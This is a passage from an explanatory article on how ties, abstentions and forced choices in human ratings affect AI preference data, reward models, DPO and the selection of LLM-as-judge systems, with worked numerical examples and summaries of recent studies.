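| Davidson's model | 2 to 1 | 40%, 40%, 20% |

The two-to-one ratio depends partly on the model's assumptions, however. Another extension, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that people call a tie unless one output seems better by a sufficient margin. In that model, A's chance of winning is *a*/(*a* + θ*b*), where a larger θ ("theta") means more ties. With θ ≈ 2.45, it also fits the 100 votes exactly, but the ratio of strengths is about 1.63 to 1. Votes on a single pair aren't enough to tell which model is right.

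Rankings also usually need one value of ν for many pairs, and ties then affect the estimated strengths in Davidson's model too. Suppose other pairs have fixed ν at √2, and a new pair gets 20 wins for A, 10 for B and 70 ties. A wins twice as often as B, but 70 ties are more than the model predicts for any pair, so the excess pulls the estimated strengths closer together, to a ratio of about 1.4 to 1. This estimate is sensible if the ties occurred because A and B are similar, but not if people asked this pair easier questions.

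### What makes ties common

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 votes that named a winner. The median tie rate was 11.4 percent across all pairs and 21.1 percent among closely matched models, where the stronger one won no more than 60 percent of those votes. The second figure probably rests on few pairs, since only six of the 34 in Lee's main analysis were that close. Across all pairs, ties were more common when the winner's margin was smaller (correlation of −0.575).

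If ties cluster where models are similar, dropping them makes differences look easier to detect. Lee found larger margins after dropping ties than after counting them as half-votes, and therefore a smaller apparent need for further judgments. Lee's rule of thumb for the number of judgments is

$$n\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

where δ ("delta") is how far the true win rate is from 50 percent. This number gives a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. In the example with 40 ties, dropping them gives a δ of 0.167 and calls for about 95 judgments, while half-votes give a δ of 0.10 and call for 263.

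Much of that gap comes from the arithmetic. If 40 percent of people call a tie, a researcher must collect about 158 comparisons to get 95 votes that pick a winner. The figure for half-votes is too high because the formula assumes that every vote is a full win or loss. Half-votes vary less because a tie always falls in the middle, and allowing for this lowers the requirement to about 158 as well. Dropping ties therefore doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed, but a researcher who drops them without planning for the loss will collect too few.

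When there are too few comparisons, people can also mistake an inconclusive result for a tie. Lee argues that when a vote shows no significant difference between two models, the study was often too small to detect one. Even on BigCodeArena, a site where voters can run the code that two models wrote, 27 of 66 model pairs were within ten percentage points of an even split after Lee dropped the ties and "both bad" votes.

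Tang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about what ties mean. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives one point for a win and half a point for a draw. A model rated 200 points above another is expected to average about 0.76 points per comparison, so a draw lowers its rating. If someone asks both models for two plus two and both answer four, the higher-rated model loses rating points even though no answer could have been better.

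Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems on three Arena datasets with between 24,000 and 106,000 comparisons each. They updated ratings only after a win or loss but still predicted every result, including draws. Prediction accuracy rose by an average of 0.5 to 3.0 percent in relative terms, depending on the rating system. On one dataset of AI search tools, for example, Elo's accuracy rose from 43.9 to 45.0 percent. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help, so the improvement came from omitting draws.

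The AI model GPT-4.1 also scored 3,000 of the prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 percent more common on prompts it scored as very easy and 35 percent more common on those it scored as highly objective. Draws were almost equally common whether the two competing models' ratings were close or far apart. Tang and colleagues conclude that a draw mostly reflects the prompt rather than equal ability between the models.

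The evidence on prompts is useful, but the weak link with ratings shows less than it seems to, because Davidson's model also predicts one. The table uses ν = √2.

| Ratio of strengths | Gap in Elo points | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 29% | 41% | 29% |
| 2 to 1 | 120 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 to 1 | 241 | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| 10 to 1 | 400 | 65% | 29% | 6% |

A 120-point gap between two models' ratings hardly changes the tie rate. Ties could therefore reflect similar replies and still be weak evidence about the models' overall ratings, because two unequal models will often write equally good answers to a particular prompt.

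Lee's tie rates fall faster than Davidson's model predicts as the gap between two models grows. If closely matched models tie 21.1 percent of the time, a model that wins 82 percent of the votes that pick a winner, the median in Lee's data, should still tie about 17 percent of the time. Tang and colleagues also seem to count something different from Lee. Draws made up 30 to 40 percent of their comparisons, close to the combined share of ties and "both bad" votes that Chen and colleagues report, so Tang and colleagues' draws probably include both. Two models can both fail on a hard prompt even if their ratings are far apart, so counting "both bad" votes as draws would weaken any link between draws and close ratings.

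A ranking could use both findings by letting ν vary with the prompt. A tie on an easy sum would then hardly affect the ratings, while a tie on a difficult legal question would count as better evidence that the models are similar.

### Training on ties

A reward model can learn from a tie if the developer labels it 0.5, halfway between a win for A and a win for B. Training then moves the two scores towards each other, because the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer an even chance of winning only when their scores are equal. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) instead trains a reward model with Rao and Kupper's formula. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) builds both Rao and Kupper's model and Davidson's into DPO, so that training widens the gap between scores when a pair has a winner and narrows it when the pair is tied.

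Ties have a weaker effect on scores in models that assign them their own probability. If A has twice B's strength, a tie in Davidson's model with ν = √2 pulls their scores together about 40 percent less strongly than a label of 0.5 does in the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who has many ties on easy prompts might prefer this weaker effect. Xu and colleagues cite the work on DPO among recent research that found modelling ties can improve what a system learns from preferences.

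Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) found in *RENEW* that how they treated ties made little consistent difference. They trained AI models to predict what happens after each move in small puzzles, using 10,000 comparisons between possible outcomes. They either dropped ties or labelled them 0.5, and tested both options with two training methods on three puzzles. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, including ties reduced one method's average error from 0.115 to 0.086 but raised the other's from 0.078 to 0.085. Most of the differences were within the margin of error.

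This is weak evidence about ties from people, since a program supplied all the labels and declared a tie only when two predictions had exactly the same error. People also click "tie" because they are tired, unsure or unable to weigh one merit against another, and in those cases a label of 0.5 would teach the system something false.

### A theory that allows abstention

Davidson's model allows for ties but not for people who can't compare two replies at all. In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of choice in which the probabilities of picking A and picking B may add up to less than 1. If people pick A 50 percent of the time and B 20 percent of the time, they abstain the other 30 percent. Unlike a tie, an abstention doesn't imply that A and B are equally good.

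The theory treats outputs as points on a network and links two of them if people always choose between them rather than abstain. It limits where links can be missing. Suppose people looking for an indoor activity in Seoul always choose when comparing a library with a zoo or with a maze, and usually prefer the zoo and the maze to the library. Under the theory, they must also be willing to choose between the zoo and the maze. The theory also requires that if people prefer one option to another but sometimes abstain, a chain of easier choices connects the two.

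The condition in the Seoul example seems too strong for AI replies. A rater may be unable to choose between the complete answer about painkillers and the clear one, but nobody would hesitate to say that both are better than a blank page. Zhou and colleagues show that developers can justify training methods like DPO without assuming that people always choose, but they describe their experiment as a toy one. Testing whether real raters abstain in the pattern the theory requires would take data that records abstentions, which Arena's four buttons can't record.

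### Paying people to skip

An option to skip is of little use if skipping costs the rater money. Suppose a company pays ten cents for each comparison and nothing for a skip. A rater who spends a minute reading two replies and can't choose won't be paid for that minute unless they guess. If the company pays for skips too, the quickest way to earn money is to skip everything. Neither arrangement gives raters a reason to skip only when they are unsure, because the pay doesn't depend on whether they are right.

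Quality checks, by contrast, can make raters skip too much. Brown and Pope blamed such checks when Mechanical Turk workers withheld answers they partly knew. So a company that pays per label and rejects careless work can't easily predict whether its raters will skip too little or too much.

LMArena notes that its voters are unpaid and vote out of interest. But it reveals the two models' names immediately after a vote, so a curious visitor has a reason to vote even when unsure.

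Shah and Zhou proposed a payment rule for this problem in *Double or Nothing* (2015). The collector mixes in some questions with known answers, without telling workers which they are. Each worker starts with a small bonus. On these check questions, the bonus doubles with each right answer, stays the same after a skip, and falls to zero after any wrong answer. If a worker's best answer has probability *p* of being right, answering multiplies the expected bonus by 2*p* and skipping leaves it unchanged, so answering raises the expected bonus only when *p* is above 50 percent.

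Doubling doesn't work for a choice between two replies, because the better guess always has at least a 50 percent chance of being right. To make people answer only when they are more than *T* sure, the collector should instead multiply the bonus by 1/*T* for each right answer. For a threshold of 75 percent, the multiplier is 4/3. The table shows the bonus for a batch with three check questions and a starting bonus of 27 cents.

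| Results on the three check questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Three right | 64 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 48 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 36 cents |
| Three skipped | 27 cents |
| Any wrong | Nothing |

A rater who already has 48 cents and is 60 percent sure of the last answer expects 0.6 × 64 = 38 cents from answering, so skipping is better. A rater who is 90 percent sure expects 58 cents and should answer. Since any comparison could be a check, the same reasoning applies to every comparison.

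The number of checks is a compromise. With three, someone who skips everything still gets 42 percent of the largest possible bonus. With ten, that share falls to about 6 percent, but a careful rater who gets each check right 95 percent of the time has only a 60 percent chance of keeping any bonus. Raters who dislike risk will then skip questions they should answer, as many students do in exams with penalties.

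Preferences pose a harder problem, because the checks need right answers. A collector can use pairs in which one reply contains a planted factual error, or pairs on which nearly all earlier raters agreed. On matters of taste, such as whether a poem should rhyme, the same payment would reward people for predicting the majority and lead those with unusual preferences to skip. Some checks should also pair equally good replies, such as two copies of one reply with trivial changes in wording, and count "tie" as the right answer. If "tie" were as safe as a skip on every check, unsure raters could click it instead of skipping, and the collector again couldn't tell a judgment from an abstention.

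## What forced ratings do to AI feedback and evaluation

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model rate AI outputs instead. To choose this automated judge, they usually have several people label each item in a test set, treat the majority answer as correct, and keep the candidate that agrees with it most often. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can favour the wrong judge when raters must pick one answer but more than one is reasonable.

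### Picking one answer or marking every reasonable one

Suppose three people must say whether the comment "Only a fool would vote for this budget" is toxic. It insults some voters, but mildly for an online argument.

| Rater | Answers the rater finds reasonable | Answer when picking one |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Yes" and "no" | "Yes" |
| B | "Yes" and "no" | "No" |
| C | Only "no" | "No" |

A and B hold the same view but appear to disagree. B and C appear to agree, although C rejects an answer that B accepts. If people who accept both answers pick "yes" a quarter of the time, two of them will give different answers 37.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). A developer who saw these differing answers could wrongly conclude that the raters were careless or had different standards.

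Guerdan and colleagues compare two rating formats. In what they call "forced choice", raters pick exactly one option, even if "tie" or "maybe" is on the list. In the other, raters mark every answer they find reasonable. For a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the forced-choice instructions tell uncertain raters to "just choose the best category".

Someone who marks both "yes" and "no" may be judging that the comment fits either description, or may have no idea. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) used a format that can separate these two cases. For each image of a digit, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. They could answer "yes" for both 4 and 9 if the shape fit either, and "unsure" if they couldn't tell.

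### How acceptable answers become ratings

In Guerdan and colleagues' model, a rater first works out which answers are reasonable and may overlook one. If more than one answer remains, the rater then picks one. For a single item, the ratings are

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

The list θ* ("theta star") gives the share of raters who, after careful thought, would accept only "yes", only "no", or both. The error matrix *E* gives the chance that a rater who holds one of these views ends up with the same set of answers or a different one. The forced-selection matrix *F* gives the chance that a rater with a given set picks each answer when forced to choose one, and *O* is the share of raters who pick each answer.

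Suppose 20 percent of raters would accept only "yes" for the comment about the budget, 30 percent only "no", and 50 percent both. A fifth of the last group overlook "yes" and treat "no" as the only reasonable answer. The rest of that group pick "yes" a quarter of the time. The calculation is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.25\\0&1&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0.2\\0&0&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.3\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

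After the first step, 20 percent accept only "yes", 40 percent only "no" and 40 percent both. A quarter of those who accept both pick "yes", so 30 percent pick "yes" in total. If the same people could mark every reasonable answer, 60 percent would mark "yes", and 70 percent would if nobody overlooked anything.

An analyst who sees only the 30 percent can't recover these figures, because the same result would occur if 30 percent of raters accepted only "yes", 70 percent accepted only "no", and nobody accepted both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without errors, pick-one ratings reveal what raters find acceptable only if every possible set of acceptable answers has its own option. Here, that would mean adding a "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

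### Choosing an automated judge

A judge can match people's pick-one answers without matching what they find acceptable. Suppose a website removes a comment if at least half of raters would mark "toxic" as a reasonable description. The website can use either of two judges, and each rates the comment many times in both formats, picking one label and marking every reasonable label.

| | Picks "yes" | Marks "yes" as reasonable | Majority of pick-one answers | What the website would do |
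|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 60% | "No" | Remove |
| Judge A | 30% | 35% | "No" | Keep |
| Judge B | 55% | 65% | "Yes" | Remove |

Judge A scores better on the usual check because its pick-one answers match the human ones exactly, but judge B leads the website to the decision its human raters would support.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how often this kind of reversal occurs on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether comments were toxic, whether summaries were fluent and whether statements were factually consistent with a source. They chose judges by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well each chosen judge decided which outputs to filter out and estimated how many outputs had a given property.

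The final version of the paper covers nine commercial language models and reports that the usual checks can select a judge that performs up to 31 percent worse than the one selected using mark-all ratings. An early version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported a loss of up to 34 percent, based on five models and one set of online comments.

The usual checks sometimes worked. On one task about whether a statement follows from a sentence, the judge that scored best on a standard agreement measure also gave the best estimate of how many items had that property. On the fluency of summaries, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one agreement measure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Newer models have long overtaken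 both, so the gap between current judges may differ.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they include no data from people marking every answer they found reasonable. The existing datasets contained only pick-one ratings, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the mark-all ratings using one number, β ("beta"). This is the chance that someone who picked the negative answer, such as "not fluent", would also accept the positive one. They assumed that anyone who picked the positive answer accepted nothing else.

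The researchers had no human data from which to estimate β, so they tried the range they found in the judges, which had answered in both formats. On fluency, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. When they set β for people at zero or a low value, measures that compared the full spread of ratings did almost as well as their own method. The gap widened once β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Measures based on majority labels did worse even at low values. How much developers lose by using pick-one ratings therefore depends on the unmeasured value of β in people.

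The experiments also use mark-all ratings to define good performance, which gives methods based on those ratings an advantage. That standard suits a website that wants to remove anything many people could reasonably call toxic, but it is less suitable for a developer who wants to predict which single label people would choose.

The toxicity task shows another problem with existing data. Guerdan and colleagues list "no" and "unsure" as a single category there, so a rater who can't decide counts as finding the comment harmless.

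Guerdan and colleagues suggest that developers who already have pick-one ratings collect both pick-one and mark-all ratings on a small sample, then use it to correct the rest. In the budget example, 70 percent of raters pick "no", and three-sevenths of them, or 30 percent of all raters, would also mark "yes". Adding them to the 30 percent who pick "yes" gives the correct mark-all figure of 60 percent. In the experiments, 100 pairs of ratings were enough for this correction to work almost as well as full mark-all data. But the simulation used the same β for every item in a task, as the correction assumes. If raters resolve doubt differently on political insults than on sexual ones, the developer may need a separate sample for each.

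Marking every reasonable answer also takes more thought than picking one, so Guerdan and colleagues expect it to cost more. They would rather developers write clearer tasks, with a defined "maybe" or "tie".

### Whether raters have a view at all

Guerdan and colleagues assume that each rater has a stable set of answers they would accept on reflection. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training AI systems on people's ratings.) They apply Converse's idea of non-attitudes to AI feedback and sort ratings into four types.

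The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI replies on a 100-point scale. In each example, the same person gave different scores to identical replies to the same prompt.

| Type of rating | Example | Scores | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A routine greeting | 10, 50, 100 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
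| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | Ask a better question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the task or the person's attention failed | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference, though it may not be settled | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | Train on it |

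A constructed preference still contains some information. Someone who scores the neutral answer about Kanye West 87 on one occasion and 54 on another may be thinking of its balance the first time and its evasiveness the second. Both scores reflect something the person cares about, but neither is a good predictor of their next score.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a person gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because all 44 cases involved inconsistent ratings, the 57 percent classified as non-attitudes can't be taken as the share among all ratings.

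The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They treat the rating of the greeting as a non-attitude because they think the greeting gives no basis for a preference. But the person may have thought the greeting was fine and not known what number to give it, and might still reliably prefer it to a rude reply.

### Measuring inconsistency

Exact repeats are rare in AI feedback, so Ghafouri and colleagues also used software that compares the meaning of texts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (36 percent) were inconsistent.

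These percentages are hard to interpret because 15 points is about one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. If the changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 32 percent will be larger than that, whether people are erratic or steady. The size of the changes is better evidence of a problem, since 15 points is a large difference on a 100-point scale.

The PluriHarms figure also comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a gap between the scores could be correct. The other three pairs asked for much the same thing in different words, yet 29 percent of people's paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17 percent by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical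 language.

Lack of attention probably explains some of these gaps. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all of it, although someone can pass a few checks and still lose concentration on other items.

Both datasets contain scores, but developers train most reward models on comparisons. Suppose someone scores two replies 80 and 60 on Monday and 60 and 40 on Friday. Both scores changed by 20 points, so both count as inconsistent, but the person prefers the same reply each time. Developers therefore can't learn from these results how often people would reverse a choice between two replies.

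### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms. This changed the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, and the remaining annotators tended to rate prompts as more harmful.

The paper's summary also says that filtering moved average ratings by more than 13 points. In the results section, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the average by only half that gap, about 6.6 points.

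Some labels would also change if a researcher removed people at random. If 21 people split 11 to 10 on whether a prompt is harmful, and the researcher keeps a random 11 of them, the majority changes 41 percent of the time. With a 14 to 7 split, it changes about 4 percent of the time. The 18.6 percent is therefore most informative when compared with how many labels change after removing the same number of people at random.

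However, more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, which chance alone would not explain. People's inconsistency scores correlated at −0.65 with their average harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency rather than cancelling out. The limits of the scale could account for part of the link, because someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

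None of this research tests an option to abstain, because the researchers removed whole annotators rather than letting them choose which ratings to withhold. Someone who rates nuclear reactors erratically may have clear views on cruelty to animals, and removing that person discards their ratings on both subjects. With an "unsure" option, they could skip the first and answer the second.

The people who would abstain may also not be the ones the filter removes. An annotator can give scores of 100 and 0 on two occasions, feel confident both times, and so probably not click "unsure". Another may give the same hesitant answer every time and pass the filter, but abstain if allowed to. As with the deceptive questions about capital cities, an option to abstain removes only the errors that people suspect they are making.

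Filtering can also remove real minority views. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators judge a request mainly by its topic, while the other 40 judge it by its apparent purpose. Those 40 will give different scores to requests that the software classes as similar, so a filter may remove these annotators as inconsistent. If 33 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 call a particular request harmful, the full group votes 57 to 43 that it is harmless. If the filter removes all 40, the vote becomes 33 to 27 that it is harmful.

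Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter is less likely to remove mainly one social group. It could still remove people who share a way of judging harm, and the gap in average ratings suggests that the two halves did judge differently. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

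### Reasons to make raters choose

A rater comparing two chatbot replies can reread both, whereas someone answering a survey question about the estate tax has to recall what the tax is and imagine what abolishing it would do. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a survey question, and that many raters have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They are mainly concerned with judgments about values, such as whether a political answer is neutral or advice is appropriate.

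Weak preferences can also be useful in large numbers. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a developer can defend training on a preference for reply A if someone chooses it in 75 percent of situations. Even guesses do limited harm if they are random. Suppose 70 of 100 raters have a view and 80 percent of them prefer A, while the other 30 toss coins. On average, A gets 71 votes. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two replies' scores is the natural log of the ratio of their votes. The guesses shrink that gap from 1.39 (among raters with a view) to 0.90, but A still scores higher.

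That shrinkage matters more if raters guess more often on some subjects than on others. If 60 of the 100 raters guess at random on medical questions, A gets only 62 votes and the gap falls to 0.49, although the raters with a view prefer A just as strongly. The reward model would then learn a weaker preference for good medical answers than for good answers on familiar subjects.

Guesses distort results most when unsure raters all rely on the same cue. Suppose 100 raters compare a short, accurate reply with a longer one. Of the 70 who have a view, 42 prefer the short reply and 28 prefer the longer one. The other 30 can't tell which is better and choose the longer one, so it wins by 58 votes to 42.

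The other argument for making raters choose is that they may overuse an option to abstain. Krosnick found in survey experiments that many people choose "don't know" even on familiar questions. Language models' stated choices also shift when they can give neutral answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that allowing such answers changed how well 24 models' stated values matched their choices in specific dilemmas.

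Letting raters abstain can lose its benefit if they abstain too often. Suppose 80 of 100 raters choose the better reply 65 percent of the time, and the other 20 do so 52 percent of the time. The table compares the better reply's average lead with its standard deviation.

| Who answers | Average lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Lead divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 24.8 votes | 9.6 votes | 2.6 |
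| Only the 80 better raters | 24 votes | 8.5 votes | 2.8 |
| Only 60 of the 80 better raters | 18 votes | 7.4 votes | 2.4 |

Letting the 20 weaker raters abstain makes the result slightly more reliable. But if 20 of the better raters also abstain to save effort, the result is less reliable than if everyone had answered. In this example, the option to abstain stops improving reliability once about 13 of the better raters use it. That number would be higher if a stronger cue were misleading the unsure raters.

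### Testing an "unsure" option

A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned AI annotators to work with or without an "unsure" or tie option and compared the quality of the labels or of the resulting AI systems. Research on annotation offers only indirect evidence.

The study of digit images, *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, gave all its annotators an "unsure" option. It cites earlier work for the claim that such an option helps identify ambiguous images and doesn't encourage satisficing. The study can't test whether the option encourages satisficing, because it had no group without the option. It also excluded annotators from the final dataset if they failed any of three checks with known answers, which may have discouraged shortcuts.

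In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators checked whether a set of articles supported various claims. They agreed less often on claims about which they had expressed uncertainty, which suggests that developers can use expressed doubt to find difficult or ambiguous items. Some disagreements came from mistakes, and others from reasonable differences in how people read a claim or its evidence.

A proper experiment could randomly assign raters to one of four formats for choosing between two replies: no extra options, a "tie" option, an "unsure" option, or both. Separate groups are necessary because a rater without an "unsure" button may use "tie" to abstain. All four groups should see the same mix of prompts and have the same budget, since the same money could buy more comparisons in a quicker format.

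Raters who can abstain will tend to skip hard comparisons, so the researchers should not judge the formats only by the accuracy of the answers people give. It would be fairer to train a reward model on each group's data and compare the models on the same separate set of replies, including hard ones, with labels from experts or objective checks. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 73 percent accuracy would require about 3,550 independent test comparisons per model. The researchers would also have to repeat the training with data from different groups of people to learn whether the results depend on the particular raters.
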